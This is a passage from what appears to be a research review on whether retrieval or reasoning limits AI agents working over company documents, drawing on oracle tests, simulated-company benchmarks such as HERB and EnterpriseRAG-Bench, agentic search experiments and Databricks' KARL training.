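That result shows that the gold pages contain the answers, but not that Gemini would also reach 99.4%, since the main results don't include the same condition for models. The questions are also relatively easy for anyone with the right page, because each answer must appear in the text of the evidence and 83% of the questions need evidence from only one place in the documents. The test also reserves a fifth of its questions for ones that no model could answer at the time, which lowers the agents' scores.

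MADQA's error analysis is more mixed than its human oracle result. Of 3,273 wrong answers from agents that used keyword search, 35.7% came from the wrong document and 23.0% from the wrong page of the right document. In another 28.8%, the agent had the right page but still answered wrongly, and the rest were refusals. Weaker models account for most of the search failures. MADQA concludes that retrieval is largely solved for the strongest models and that their remaining bottleneck is extracting the answer, but it still names retrieval as the main bottleneck overall, based on the human oracle result.

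In company filings, search often finds the right document but misses the needed pages. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) tested search with 150 questions about reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. The best standard search had the right filing among its top five results for 93% of questions, but found only 46% of the needed pages. Even when searching only the right filing, it found just 60% of them. Annual reports repeat the same templates and similar tables every year, so the wrong page can look much like the right one.

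A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, produced the right figure on 12% of the 50 questions that ask for a number when it used the standard search, 26% when the search covered only the right filing and 34% when it covered only the right pages. Better retrieval nearly tripled the score, but the model still got about two-thirds of the figures wrong with the right pages supplied. A 7-billion-parameter model is weak at this kind of calculation, and a stronger one would probably gain more from better retrieval.

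*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) attributed about 49% of 20,682 failures by twenty models to retrieval and 45% to comprehension. The comprehension share was lower in an earlier round with eleven models, and it rose because the larger set included more models with weak comprehension. These percentages therefore depend as much on which models were tested as on the task.

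All of these tests use public documents. In MADQA, six strong models guessed 11% of answers from the question alone, mostly from memory, but they would have no memory of a private contract.

Most companies keep drafts, outdated copies and files that only some employees may open, which makes their data harder to search than a public archive of mostly finished documents that anyone can read. But a support manager's question is often easier to search for than the web research questions, because it usually names the customer and the web research questions are deliberately hard to search for. The sizes of these gaps shouldn't be applied to company data, though search will probably still find only some of the evidence there.

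### Tasks that end in an action

Oracle tests give nearly the opposite result when the agent has to act on the evidence. Khan and Farea (2026), in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, built a benchmark called OData-Proc, named after OData, a standard that lets programs read and write records in business software. A typical task is to create a purchase order for a supplier and then record the arrival of the goods. The agent must pick the right services, call them in the right order, and fill in the required fields with permitted codes. For example, the code for a standard purchase order is NB, but an agent that hasn't seen the list of codes may write NORMAL. A simulated server checks every call against the published descriptions of the services.

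Khan and Farea compared two agents, both running on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Their own agent's search returns a full specification, with required fields, permitted codes and the next step in the business process. The simpler agent's search returns only names. On 26 tasks, with three runs each, their agent completed 19.2% of runs and the simpler one 29.5%. When both received the correct specifications at the start, they completed 25.6% and 35.9% respectively. Perfect retrieval raised each agent's completion rate by about six percentage points, but most runs still failed.

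The remaining failures came mainly from not using the tools and from sending incomplete records. With the correct specification in its context, Khan and Farea's agent supplied the required fields only 25% of the time, and the simpler agent did so 8% of the time.

On the same 26 tasks, counting failures by cause overstated how much better retrieval would help. Without the oracle, the agents' searches had missed something in 43 of the 63 failed runs of one agent and 40 of the 55 failed runs of the other, or about 70% of the failures. Giving the agents everything produced only five more completed runs out of 78 for each, so in most of the runs where retrieval had failed, the model would have failed anyway at the next stage. The shares of retrieval failures reported for the six search agents and for the financial texts could also include failures that better retrieval would not have prevented.

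Supplying evidence prevented some errors. In a separate probe of 56 requests that each implied a specific code, the simpler agent made an invalid call in 100 of the 127 runs that tried to write a record, and it invented 60 codes. When Khan and Farea added the lists of permitted codes to its search results, it stopped inventing codes, but 59 of 128 writing runs still had an invalid call, mostly because of wrong fields. Their own agent, given the full specification, made invalid calls in 3 of 101. The server checked calls against the same descriptions that the agent read, so these figures measure whether the agent followed its instructions, not whether it would work on a live system.

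A 30-billion-parameter model is far from the best available in 2026, and 26 tasks are few. But a test with much stronger models suggests that the model's weakness explains only part of the low scores. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a simulated bank, where a customer, played by another model, asks for help with cards, accounts and disputes. Only the bank's roughly 700 internal documents describe the rules and some of the tools. An average task needs 19 of these documents and about ten tool calls, and it counts as solved only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

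In Sierra's test, agents solved about 2% of the tasks without the documents. With search, they averaged between 17% and 19%, depending on the search method. When given exactly the documents they needed, they averaged 32%, and the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, solved 39.7%. Inadequate documents can't explain the remaining failures, because two reviewers per task had checked that the documents were enough and had worked through a solution by hand. Newer models do better with their own search. In a later update, Sierra reported about 63 points of room for improvement, which puts the best score at about 37%.

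An agent can have the bank's documents and still fail. For example, the bank automatically refuses a higher credit limit while the customer has a dispute open. When a customer asks to open a dispute and then to raise their limit in the same conversation, many agents carry out the requests in that order, and the bank refuses the increase. To avoid this, the agent has to see that a rule in one of the documents affects the order of two requests that look unrelated.

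The gold documents also didn't contain everything the agent needed, so it still had to look up the customer's accounts and check claims against the database. Across all the test's configurations, most of which used ordinary search, about 4% of failures came from agents that took the customer's word for something they could have verified, such as that the bank had approved a dispute. Better document search wouldn't prevent that mistake, because the evidence is in the database.

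The next table compares the oracle tests. Its last column divides the points gained from gold evidence by the points the agent was missing without it.

| Task | Reader | Own search | Gold evidence | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on mixed PDFs | People | 82.2% | 99.4% | 97% |
| Web research questions | Six agents on average, then GPT-4o | 59.5% | 87.5% | 69% |
| News questions | GPT-5 | 60% | 86% | 65% |
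| Figures from company filings | Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 34% | 25% |
| Bank customer service | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 20% |
| Business software calls, simpler agent | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 29.5% | 35.9% | 9% |
| Business software calls, fuller specifications | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.2% | 25.6% | 8% |

Retrieval accounts for the largest loss in the first three rows, where the evidence more or less states the answer. It doesn't in the other rows, where the model has to calculate a figure or carry out a procedure. The weakest models are also in the lower rows, so the table can't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the model. The bank test is the best guide to the effect of the task, because a strong model still failed most of its tasks when given the right documents.

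For the outage credits, this suggests that gold evidence would help a lot with listing the customers who qualify but less with posting each credit correctly.

### Why the gap overstates the gain from better search

Gold evidence supplies the right documents and also removes the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the wrong ones by putting the bank's entire set of documents into the prompt, so that nothing was missing. The best scores were about 12%, against roughly 33% for the same models with only the needed documents. The gap of roughly 20 points comes entirely from leaving out the documents that weren't needed. A better search engine can close some of the gap by returning less irrelevant text, but it would have to leave out nearly all of it to close the gap completely.

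The gold set also reveals part of the plan, because narrowing 700 documents to 19 shows the agent which of the bank's rules apply. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports a comparable test on retail data, in which gold evidence brought the system to 97–99% accuracy, but supplying only a correct plan also raised scores.

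In MADQA, people who searched for themselves sometimes misread what they found, for example by mistaking the person who signed a document for the person who approved it. These mistakes almost disappeared when people were given the gold pages. Part of the gain from 82.2% to 99.4% therefore comes from better reading, although an oracle test counts all of it as retrieval.

Ordinary runs can also overstate how much better retrieval would help. In the OData-Proc subset, Khan and Farea's agent completed 43% of the runs in which its own search had found everything, and none of the others. By the formula for accuracy, perfect retrieval should therefore lift the agent to 43%, but it reached only 25.6% in the oracle test. The likely reason is that tasks whose specifications are easy to find are also easier to carry out, so the agent's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

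Better search can sometimes close most of the gap. Kobeissi and Langlais trained a model to rank whole pages of filings before searching within them, and the share of correct figures rose from 12% to 30%, close to the 34% that Qwen2.5 7B reached when the search covered only the right pages. Each question in that test concerns a single filing, and the main difficulty is picking the right page. The ranker had also been trained on labelled pages from other filings of the same kind. It beat the best standard search by a wide margin on annual reports, but on earnings call transcripts, which were rare in its training data, it found 10% of the needed pages while the standard search found 36%.

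## Tests in simulated companies

Most of the oracle tests above use public documents, because companies rarely let researchers publish their mail, tickets and contracts. Researchers who do get access usually can't share their test data. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned records of real office work with agents into 852 tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, scored 0.663 on a subset of 120 tasks that people had checked. The paper's method is public but its data is not, so outside researchers can't see where the agent failed.

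Inventing a company avoids the confidentiality problem and makes the right answers easier to know. In a real archive, nobody can be sure that all the relevant evidence has been identified. But a simulated company can be created with exactly 40 customers who qualify for a credit, so the correct number is known.

### Building the company

Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WinSyn*, generate a simulated company from the top down. They rejected letting language models play the employees and keeping whatever they write, because such simulations wander off course and nobody would know the right answers to questions about the result. Their program expands a short document, such as a newsletter about a project, into a staff of 20 to 25 people, then into large pieces of work that depend on each other, then into tasks, and finally into a diary of who did what each day. A model writes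 the questions and answers from the diary, and only then writes the employees' emails, which may add detail but may not change any answer. The agent under test sees only the emails.

Choubey and colleagues at Salesforce built the HERB test by starting with the questions. Experts wrote 41 question templates by hand, including one about which features a team discussed but never built. They then designed nine workflows. In one, a product manager shares a plan in a chat channel, revises it after comments and presents it in a meeting. A language model wrote the messages, documents and transcripts each workflow would produce. The resulting software company has 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 items. The test has 815 answerable questions and 699 that can't be answered because their workflows left out the evidence.

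The largest of these companies is Redwood Inference, a fictional AI business created for *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team works at Onyx, which makes search software for companies. Redwood has 511,962 documents from nine kinds of source, including chat, email, tickets, sales records and meeting transcripts. A model wrote the documents, and at that scale it can't reread everything it has already written, so it starts to repeat itself. When the team asked for 100 documents and gave the model only a description of the company, more than 40 nearly duplicated another in the set. The team therefore split each source into topics of at most 500 documents and had the model write one topic at a time. For documents that belong to a project, it also let the model look up related documents while writing.

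The team then made the archive messier by moving 8% of the documents to the wrong folder, adding near-copies in which some facts had changed, and scattering a few off-topic files. The 500 questions come in ten kinds. Some have their answer in a single document, some avoid the words that the document uses, some need every relevant document, and some have no answer in the archive. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) goes further in hiding evidence. It puts some values only in an attached image or a private chat room, so a search of the open channel's text can't find them.

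### Searching the material, or simply having it

The best-known claim that retrieval is the main bottleneck for company agents comes from HERB. GPT-4o scored 4.55 out of 100 without any company data and 20.61 with the best standard search, a hybrid of keyword and vector search. HERB also tested eight models as agents that could search repeatedly and look up employees, customers and code changes, and the best scored 32.96. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

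The claim about retrieval rests on a comparison of four conditions. In the first, the agent searched all of the company's material. In the second, it searched only the material on the product in question, about 3% of the total. In the third, the model received all of that product's material in its prompt and didn't have to search. The fourth was an oracle test.

| Model | Searches the company | Searches one product | Has the product's material | Has the gold evidence |
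|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.41 | 41.86 | 76.55 | 85.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.95 | 34.81 | 58.66 | 76.92 |
| GPT-4o | 32.96 | 43.41 | 38.84 | 61.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.32 | 35.27 | 18.20 | 70.07 |

Gemini scored 35 points lower when it had to search the material than when it could read all of it. The model and the material were the same in both conditions, so the loss comes from the searching. GPT-4o and Llama did better when a search cut the material down than when they had to read all of it, so Choubey and colleagues limit the claim to strong models.

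The agents also searched very little. In 21 of the 50 GPT-4o runs that the team read, the agent used only the text search, although it had eight other tools for looking up structured records. It tended to answer from the first result, which a better index wouldn't have fixed.

Gemini still scored zero on some questions when its prompt contained the gold evidence. Of 50 such failures examined, 32 involved wrong reasoning. For example, Gemini mistook people who were only discussing an earlier release for the people who had built it. In 16 others, it used only part of the evidence. When asked which customer had the most open bugs, it counted the bugs that customers had reopened but missed those that nobody had ever fixed.

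Newer models have closed much of the gap, at least on part of the test. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) reran HERB's 238 questions about content on a collection cut to 6,365 documents.

| Model | Searches | Has the gold documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.31 | 66.90 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.86 | 72.90 | 28.0 |

The scores can't be compared with those from 2025 because a different model judged the answers, but the gaps are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 57 points on the same kind of question in 2025, though with about six times as many items to search. Collection size can't explain why GPT-5.5 has a much smaller gap than Luna, a cheaper model, since both searched the same documents with the same tools. That difference is evidence against the persistence reading, at least for failures that come from how the agent gathers evidence.

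GPT-5.5 kept its gap small by reading a lot of text. It read about 598,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, counting text that it processed again at each step, compared with about 11,000 when it was given the gold documents. Luna read 219,000. A strong model can partly make up for poor search by reading much more, but this costs more.

GPT-5.5 also lost 33 points when it was given the gold documents, about seven times as many as it lost by having to search for them. A strict judge may account for some of that loss, but retrieval no longer looks like the largest source of lost points for that model on those questions.

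*EGI-BENCH*, a suite from 2026, combines HERB with seven other tests. Its overall scores range from 39.4 for GPT-4o mini to 66.6 for GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on retrieval. The overall score is a poor measure of progress on HERB because it also covers planning, tool use, safety and programming.

### Half a million documents

EnterpriseRAG-Bench compares three ways to search one large archive. Keyword search and vector search each return ten documents. The third method is an agent that has up to ten minutes per question to list folders and search files for exact text in a command shell. GPT-5.4 wrote the final answers for all three, so differences in the scores come from the search.

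| | Keyword search | Vector search | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Needed facts in the answer | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Needed documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Irrelevant documents per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Correct on simple questions (175) | 79.4% | 50.3% | 65.7% |
| Correct on reworded questions (125) | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
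| Correct when every document matters (20) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Correct when the answer is absent (20) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple questions show the effect of a missed document most clearly. Each has a single gold document, so the share of documents found is r in the accuracy formula. Keyword search found 77.7% of these documents and led to 79.4% correct answers. The shell agent found 61.7% and answered 65.7% correctly, while vector search found 48.6% and led to 50.3% correct answers. Accuracy rises by about one point for each point of recall, which matches the formula when the model is almost always right with the document and almost always wrong without it. For simple lookups in a large archive, retrieval is therefore the largest source of lost accuracy.

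The pattern is less clear for questions that need every relevant document. The shell agent found 59.0% of those documents and keyword search found 46.5%, but the agent answered seven of the 20 questions correctly and keyword search answered eight. Extra documents don't help much until the set is complete, as expected from the arithmetic of missed steps.

In the last row, GPT-5.4 got all 20 unanswerable questions right with every search method. Agents on HERB recognised between 6% and 64% of such questions, but GPT-5.4 is a much newer model. Twenty questions is also a small sample, and these ask about something the archive doesn't contain. They don't test whether a model can detect that its results are incomplete, for example when it has found 31 of 40 customers.

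### Why company archives are crowded

Sun and colleagues tested their suspicion that company documents resemble each other more than web pages do. They turned each document into an embedding and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For 1,000 random documents, they averaged the similarity to the ten nearest neighbours. The average was 0.83 for both Redwood and a sample of Onyx's own files, and 0.69 for a collection of web pages.

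Vector search is harder when documents' vectors are close together, because a small error in the query's vector can rank a neighbouring document above the right one. The team also ran the questions on random subsets of the archive, from 5,000 documents up to the full set. As the number of documents grew, neighbours moved closer together and recall@10 fell for both keyword and vector search.

That second experiment weakens the comparison with the web a little. If similarity rises with size, part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.69 may be due to the web collection being only about a fifth as large as Redwood. The figure for Onyx's files is stronger evidence than the one for Redwood, since Onyx is a real company.

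Redwood's topics are also less distinct than a real company's, and all its documents are somewhat about the same few things. The team sorted each archive into ten clusters of similar documents, then compared pairs from the same cluster with pairs from different ones. Same-cluster pairs were more alike by 0.20 in Onyx's files but by only 0.11 in Redwood, close to the 0.09 for the web pages. The team attributes this to the language model, which is bad at inventing the marginal and off-topic material that real offices produce.

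### Why vector search lost

Vector search did worse than keyword search even on the questions the team had reworded to favour it by avoiding the documents' own words. The team suggests that embedding models are trained on public text, which contains few project codenames, internal acronyms, tickets or sales records. If a model hasn't learned a codename's meaning well, it can't place the query near the right document, whereas keyword search only has to match the string.

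The geometric limit on single-vector embeddings is an unlikely cause, because it matters when queries must return many different combinations of documents, and 390 of the 500 questions have one gold document. The problem is probably in how the query is encoded, which fits what Wikum and colleagues found on public datasets.

The questions may also favour keyword search. The 175 simple ones, over a third of the test, share some words with their source documents by design. Model-written text also contains recognisable patterns, such as round timestamps and companies called "ACME", which could give a keyword search clues that real documents wouldn't.

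Keyword search doesn't always beat vector search. Jeong and colleagues took 80 questions from the same test that each need several documents, and cut the archive to 2,819 documents. With GPT-5.5 as the reader, keyword search scored 63.7 and vector search 65.1. With Luna, keyword search was ahead by two points. Both the questions and the archive size changed, so these results don't show which change removed the large gap. A company choosing between them should try both on its own files, and the hybrid is the safer default.

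Onyx also runs the public ranking, and its own product comes first. In Onyx's *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a web page that compares products on the 500 questions, Onyx with GPT-5.4 scores 72.4, ahead of the open-source agent OpenClaw (68.2) and OpenAI's file search (61.0). A test's makers know best what kind of documents and questions it contains, and can build for them without meaning to cheat. Onyx has published the documents, questions and scoring code, so others can check. Sutradhar and colleagues adapted Onyx's research agent to their own four sets of emails, and on all four it scored below a plain search agent, by 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison is more neutral, but it doesn't refute the ranking because the adapted agent is not the full product.

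Like Onyx, the software company DevRev launched its own test, and its product beat Anthropic's Claude Code on it, according to *DevRev launches Enterprise-Bench for enterprise AI agents* (Tarre, 2026).

The email sets of Sutradhar and colleagues also show that agents can miss information even in a small archive. Each set has between 127 and 181 emails, few enough for a person to read in a day. The plain search agent's answers were mostly accurate (between 0.75 and 0.88), but covered only 0.52 to 0.67 of what the reference answers contained. It did worst on long reports about a project's status. The agent either stopped before it had read enough or left out information it had read, and the archives were too small for crowding to be the cause.

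### A fact that someone mentioned once

The Dovewood question, in which a salesperson promises a credit on a call, comes from a test that contains no text written by a language model. A program by Gruenbaum and colleagues generates a financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 2,500 deals and 3,506 recorded calls. It finds a customer whose tickets would justify a credit, works out what the credit should be, and adds one sentence to the end of one call. Before asking the question, it recomputes the answer from the data that agents can reach, and drops the question if the two answers differ.

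The test has eight questions about such hidden facts. In four, the clue is a remark on a call. In three, several records look like the answer, and the agent must work out which one the company relies on. For example, a customer received three renewal offers, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. In the last question, the agent must infer the rules of a sales forecast from an old report and apply them to current data.

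The team ran six models in two agent programs, one of which could also run code, and asked each question three times. The table gives each model's better result from the two programs. For comparison, it also gives scores from the program that could run code on 27 ordinary questions, where every rule is stated in the question or a document.

| Model | Hidden facts, correct runs of 24 | 95% interval | Ordinary questions, correct of 27 |
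|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | 55–88% | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 35–72% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 12–45% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 2–26% | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 1–20% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0–14% | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did equally well on the ordinary questions, but Fable got three times as many of the hidden facts. Both can compute the answer once they know the rule, so the difference must come from finding out which rule and record apply. The effect of running code also supports this. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 to 24 on the ordinary questions, but on the hidden facts Astra scored 12 with code and 13 without.

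The remarks on calls were fairly easy to find. Before the program added its sentence, none of Dovewood's 23 calls mentioned a credit, so an agent that searched them for the word would find it in only one. Even so, only 10 of 36 runs got that question right. In a real company, several calls would mention credits, and some of the promises would contradict each other.

The questions with several similar records were much harder, and agents answered them correctly in 8 of 108 runs. The team's logs don't include the tool calls themselves, so nobody can tell whether the failures were in retrieval. An agent may never have opened the second renewal offer, or it may have read all three and ignored the dates. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents read the record that the question names, found a plausible value and stopped.

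The margins of error are wider than those in the table, which treats the 24 runs as independent when they are eight questions asked three times each. In its better program, Fable got six questions right every time and two wrong every time, so its result is closer to six out of eight than 18 out of 24. The same method then gives an interval of 41% to 93%. The test can separate the best models from the worst, but not models with similar scores, and all the results come from one generated company. The remark is also the same sentence in every company the program generates, so a future model could learn to spot it.

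### Public sources and access rules

Work inside a company sometimes needs outside facts. In DRBench, a test from 2026, agents write reports that combine internal and public information, such as how personalisation can raise sales and what a particular retailer should do about it. Each task comes with 20 internal files. Sutradhar and colleagues point out that tasks need an average of only 0.5 facts from the public web, so DRBench mostly tests finding facts in the internal files. Those files also never change or contradict each other, so the agent doesn't have to work out which version is current.

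All the tests so far let the agent read everything, apart from the private rooms in *MMEnterprise-Bench*. In a real company, the right evidence depends on who is asking. If a support manager asks an agent about the outage, the agent shouldn't answer from a confidential file about a colleague's dismissal, even if that file explains the outage best. In *Can LLMs Help You at Work?*, Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues built EnterpriseBench around this problem. It has 500 tasks in software, personnel, finance and administration, with data in separate systems and access rules for different levels of staff. The best models scored under 42%.

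Access rules make recall an incomplete measure. A search that returns every relevant document has perfect recall, but it leaks information if the person asking is allowed to see only half of them. Access rules also make it harder to tell a failed search from a correct one, since an empty result may mean that the evidence doesn't exist or that the user isn't allowed to see it.

### What invented companies leave out

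The invented text is tidier than real company text. Sun and colleagues note that their chat threads stay on the subject, whereas people in real threads wander off topic, misunderstand and interrupt each other. The average Redwood thread is about 3,400 characters long, while many real ones are a single message. This could make search easier, because there is less realistic noise, or harder, because less of the text is obviously irrelevant. The quality checks made the test tidier still. The team dropped any question when a check found a document missing from its gold evidence, whereas real archives contain many documents that answer the same question slightly differently.

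Nobody has measured how closely most of these companies resemble real ones. Onyx did compare its invented company with its own files, but Onyx is an AI software company, much like the one it invented. HERB's company also makes software, and Choubey and colleagues say that experts in healthcare or finance would need to design versions for those fields. A hospital or shipping firm may keep records in forms that none of these tests include, such as scanned pages, handwriting or a 1990s database.

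The same kind of model often writes the documents, answers the questions and marks the answers. In HERB, GPT-4o did all three. In Redwood, GPT-5.4 marked answers it had written. A model may search text more easily when a similar model wrote it, and may be more likely to accept a similar model's answers. The Era by Eon test avoids the marking problem because a program compares exact values.

The hardest thing to test in a simulated company is knowledge that no one recorded, such as an exception that a manager granted over lunch. A test question needs a known answer, and that answer has to be in the data. Even the "hidden" facts in Era by Eon can be worked out from calls, records and documents that the agent can open. On questions with an answer, an agent that searched perfectly would therefore always find what it needs, so the tests leave out every failure that no search could have prevented.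 This biases them towards the view that retrieval is the main problem. HERB's 699 unanswerable questions come closest to correcting this, but the best an agent can do on them is admit that it doesn't know, whereas an employee would ask someone.

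## Experiments that change how the agent searches

If poor retrieval limits agents, better search should raise their scores when the documents and the model stay the same. This kind of test is closer to the choices a company has than an oracle test, because a company can change its search tools but can't supply its agents with gold evidence. Many published comparisons are weaker evidence because they also change the model or the software around it.

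### From one search to a loop

Plain RAG uses one-shot search, in which the model answers from the results of a single search. If the search for the outage question returns five incident reports and no contracts, the model has to answer without the contracts.

In agentic search, the model runs the search itself. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a typical design, which a Microsoft team built on top of an existing company search engine. The model has four tools:

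- `search` sends up to five versions of a query and returns up to ten results for each, with a title, a file type and a short extract.
- `find` looks for given words inside one document.
- `open` shows up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting wherever the model chooses.
- `summarize` keeps the conversation below 128,000 tokens. The model writes down its findings and names the sources it still needs, and the software deletes the other results.

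After each result, the model either calls another tool or writes its answer. The software makes it answer after 15 rounds. For the outage, an agent could find the incident report, read which service failed, search the contracts for that service and open the clause on credits in one of them. One-shot search can't do this if the user's question doesn't name the service.

Suresh and colleagues first tested how well the agent finds web pages that help answer 861 forum questions from the BRIGHT benchmark. Recall@1 was 8.4% with one search. With the tools, it was 43.5% for GPT-5-mini and 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score was 5.9 times the one-search figure.

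That ratio overstates the benefit of the loop, because the single search was unusually poor. Microsoft's engine trades some ranking quality for speed, and it did worse than plain BM25, which reached 11.4%. The best embedding model in the comparison reached 27.8%, so the gain over a good single search is about 1.8-fold. The agent also ranked the pages after reading them, so some of the gain comes from judging the results better.

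Removing or restricting the GPT-5-mini agent's tools one at a time barely changed its Recall@1, which was 43.3% without `summarize`, 44.8% with only one query per search and 46.3% when `find` could match only exact words. These differences are well within the margins of error. The gain seems to come from being able to look again, whichever tools the agent uses. Sending several queries at once mainly saved time, cutting the average number of tool calls from 6.8 to 4.8.

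The agent did worst on questions about the programming language Pony, where its recall@1 was 7.1% at best. Each question has about seven relevant documents, so recall@1 could not exceed about 14%. But Suresh and colleagues also say that their agent tends to read a few documents deeply when it should search more widely. The outage question needs a wide search.

### A score close to perfect evidence

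On FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about 84 long company filings, the agent with GPT-5-mini answered 92% correctly. GPT-5-mini answered 94% correctly when it received the pages containing the evidence and did no searching. That difference of three questions is too small to show that either did better, since a score of 92% on 150 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%.

Evidence gathering is close to solved for this agent on this set. Perfect retrieval would add about two points, while better use of the evidence could add six. Success on filings also depends on the model that reads them, since Qwen2.5 7B got most figures wrong even with the right pages.

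The improvement over older methods is harder to interpret. Suresh and colleagues compare their 92% with 24% for plain RAG and 33% for an agent with keyword tools. Both lower figures come from *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude 3 Sonnet, a much older model. Much of the jump from 24% to 92% may therefore come from the newer model.

FinanceBench is also easy to search compared with a company's files. Each question concerns a single filing, which has an obvious owner and date and no competing drafts in other folders. The filings are public too, so a model may have memorised some of them during training.

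### Separating the loop from the search engine

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest version of the test, using the simulated archive of Redwood Inference. It kept the questions, the gold documents and the most misleading documents fixed, and added ordinary documents until the archive grew from 1,144 documents to 511,959. It compared three ways to search on a sample of 150 questions, with the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, answering throughout. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reward answers that are both correct and complete.

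| | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Found at least one gold document (full archive) | Tokens per question (full archive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot keyword search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 71.6% | 5,800 |
| Agent with file tools | 87.1 | 36.9 | 39.0% | 895,000 |
| Agent with keyword search | 90.1 | 69.4 | 78.0% | 101,000 |

The two agents had the same model and the same limit of 80 model calls. The file agent could list folders, look for exact text and read files, while the other had a BM25 search that ranked the whole archive. In the full archive, switching from file tools to BM25 search alone raised the score by 32.5 points (95% interval 24 to 41). Using the same keyword search in a loop raised the score by 14.6 points compared with using it once (95% interval 9 to 20).

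The table also indicates that retrieval was the largest source of lost points for this mid-sized model on these questions. The agent with keyword search lost 10 points in the small archive and 31 in the full one. The full archive only added irrelevant documents, so the extra 21 points were lost because the same evidence was harder to find. Some of the first 10 may also be retrieval failures, since the small archive contains misleading documents.

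Searching in a loop uses more tokens. Agentic search used about 17 times as many tokens as one-shot search on the full archive, and in Microsoft's tests it used 2.6 times as many on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench. Microsoft's trial version therefore sends simple questions to plain RAG and complicated ones to the agent.

### Training a model to search

A developer can train the model to use its tools better instead of changing the tools. *KARL* (2026), a technical report from the data company Databricks, describes an agent trained this way. The agent's only tool is vector search. Databricks trained it on the first two kinds of task in the table and tested it on all six.

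| Task | Before training | KARL | KARL, ten attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one thing that meets several conditions, on web pages | 44.7 | 58.5 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Write a report from biomedical abstracts | 66.0 | 80.2 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| Solve a technical problem from software documentation | 52.9 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| Find and calculate figures in company filings (FinanceBench) | 72.7 | 76.0 | 84.5 | 83.0 |
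| List everything that fits a description, from Wikipedia | 45.9 | 47.8 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Gather facts from a company's internal notes | 33.4 | 35.7 | 47.8 | 46.1 |
| Average | 52.6 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

The training starts from GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model. An agent explores a document collection and writes questions and answers based on what it found. The model then tries each question eight times, and other software removes the questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer. The rest of the training is reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely.

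Let s be an attempt's score (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and let β be a constant that limits how far the model may move from its old behaviour. The best new probability for an attempt then satisfies

β · ln(new probability / old probability) = s − V

where V = β · ln(average of e^(s/β) over the eight attempts). With β = 1 and four right attempts out of eight, V is 0.62. Each right attempt should then become 1.46 times as likely as before, and each wrong one 0.54 times as likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all wrong, s − V is zero and there is nothing to learn, so Databricks discards those questions. It ran the whole procedure twice, with the improved model writing the second batch of questions.

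Little of the improvement carried over to new kinds of task. The average score rose by 14 points on the two training tasks and by 2.5 points on the other four. A version trained only on the biomedical reports scored slightly lower than the untrained model on the web questions (42.2 against 44.7). Databricks also wrote its training questions from the same collections it tested on, so some of the 14 points could reflect familiarity with those documents.

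KARL gained more on the four new tasks from extra attempts than from training. Running ten attempts in parallel and having the model combine them into one answer raised the average on those tasks by another 9 points. Databricks reports that KARL matches the overall quality of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 33% lower cost and with about 47% less waiting time. According to Databricks' *Meet KARL*, the training took a few thousand GPU hours. Databricks ran the comparison itself and sells this kind of training to its customers.

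Training improved more than the model's ability to find documents. On 87 web questions where every version of the model had found all the gold documents, accuracy rose from 53% to 71%, and the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32. Most of the original searches happened after the model already had everything it needed. Swapping the search's embedding model for one of similar quality barely changed the score (57.0% and 56.8%), but removing the step that condenses earlier results cut it to 38.9%. This suggests that a good part of what looks like search skill is keeping track of evidence and knowing when to stop.

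Even so, the internal notes remain hard for every model. They are real meeting notes and plans from Databricks, tested with 57 questions such as which customers raised a particular concern. Using the same kind of search, GPT-5 scored 86.7 on FinanceBench and 37.5 on the notes. The scoring differs, since answers about the notes can earn partial credit, and without an oracle condition we can't tell how much of the gap is due to retrieval. But the gap is a strong reason not to expect FinanceBench scores on company data.

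### Giving the search engine the instructions

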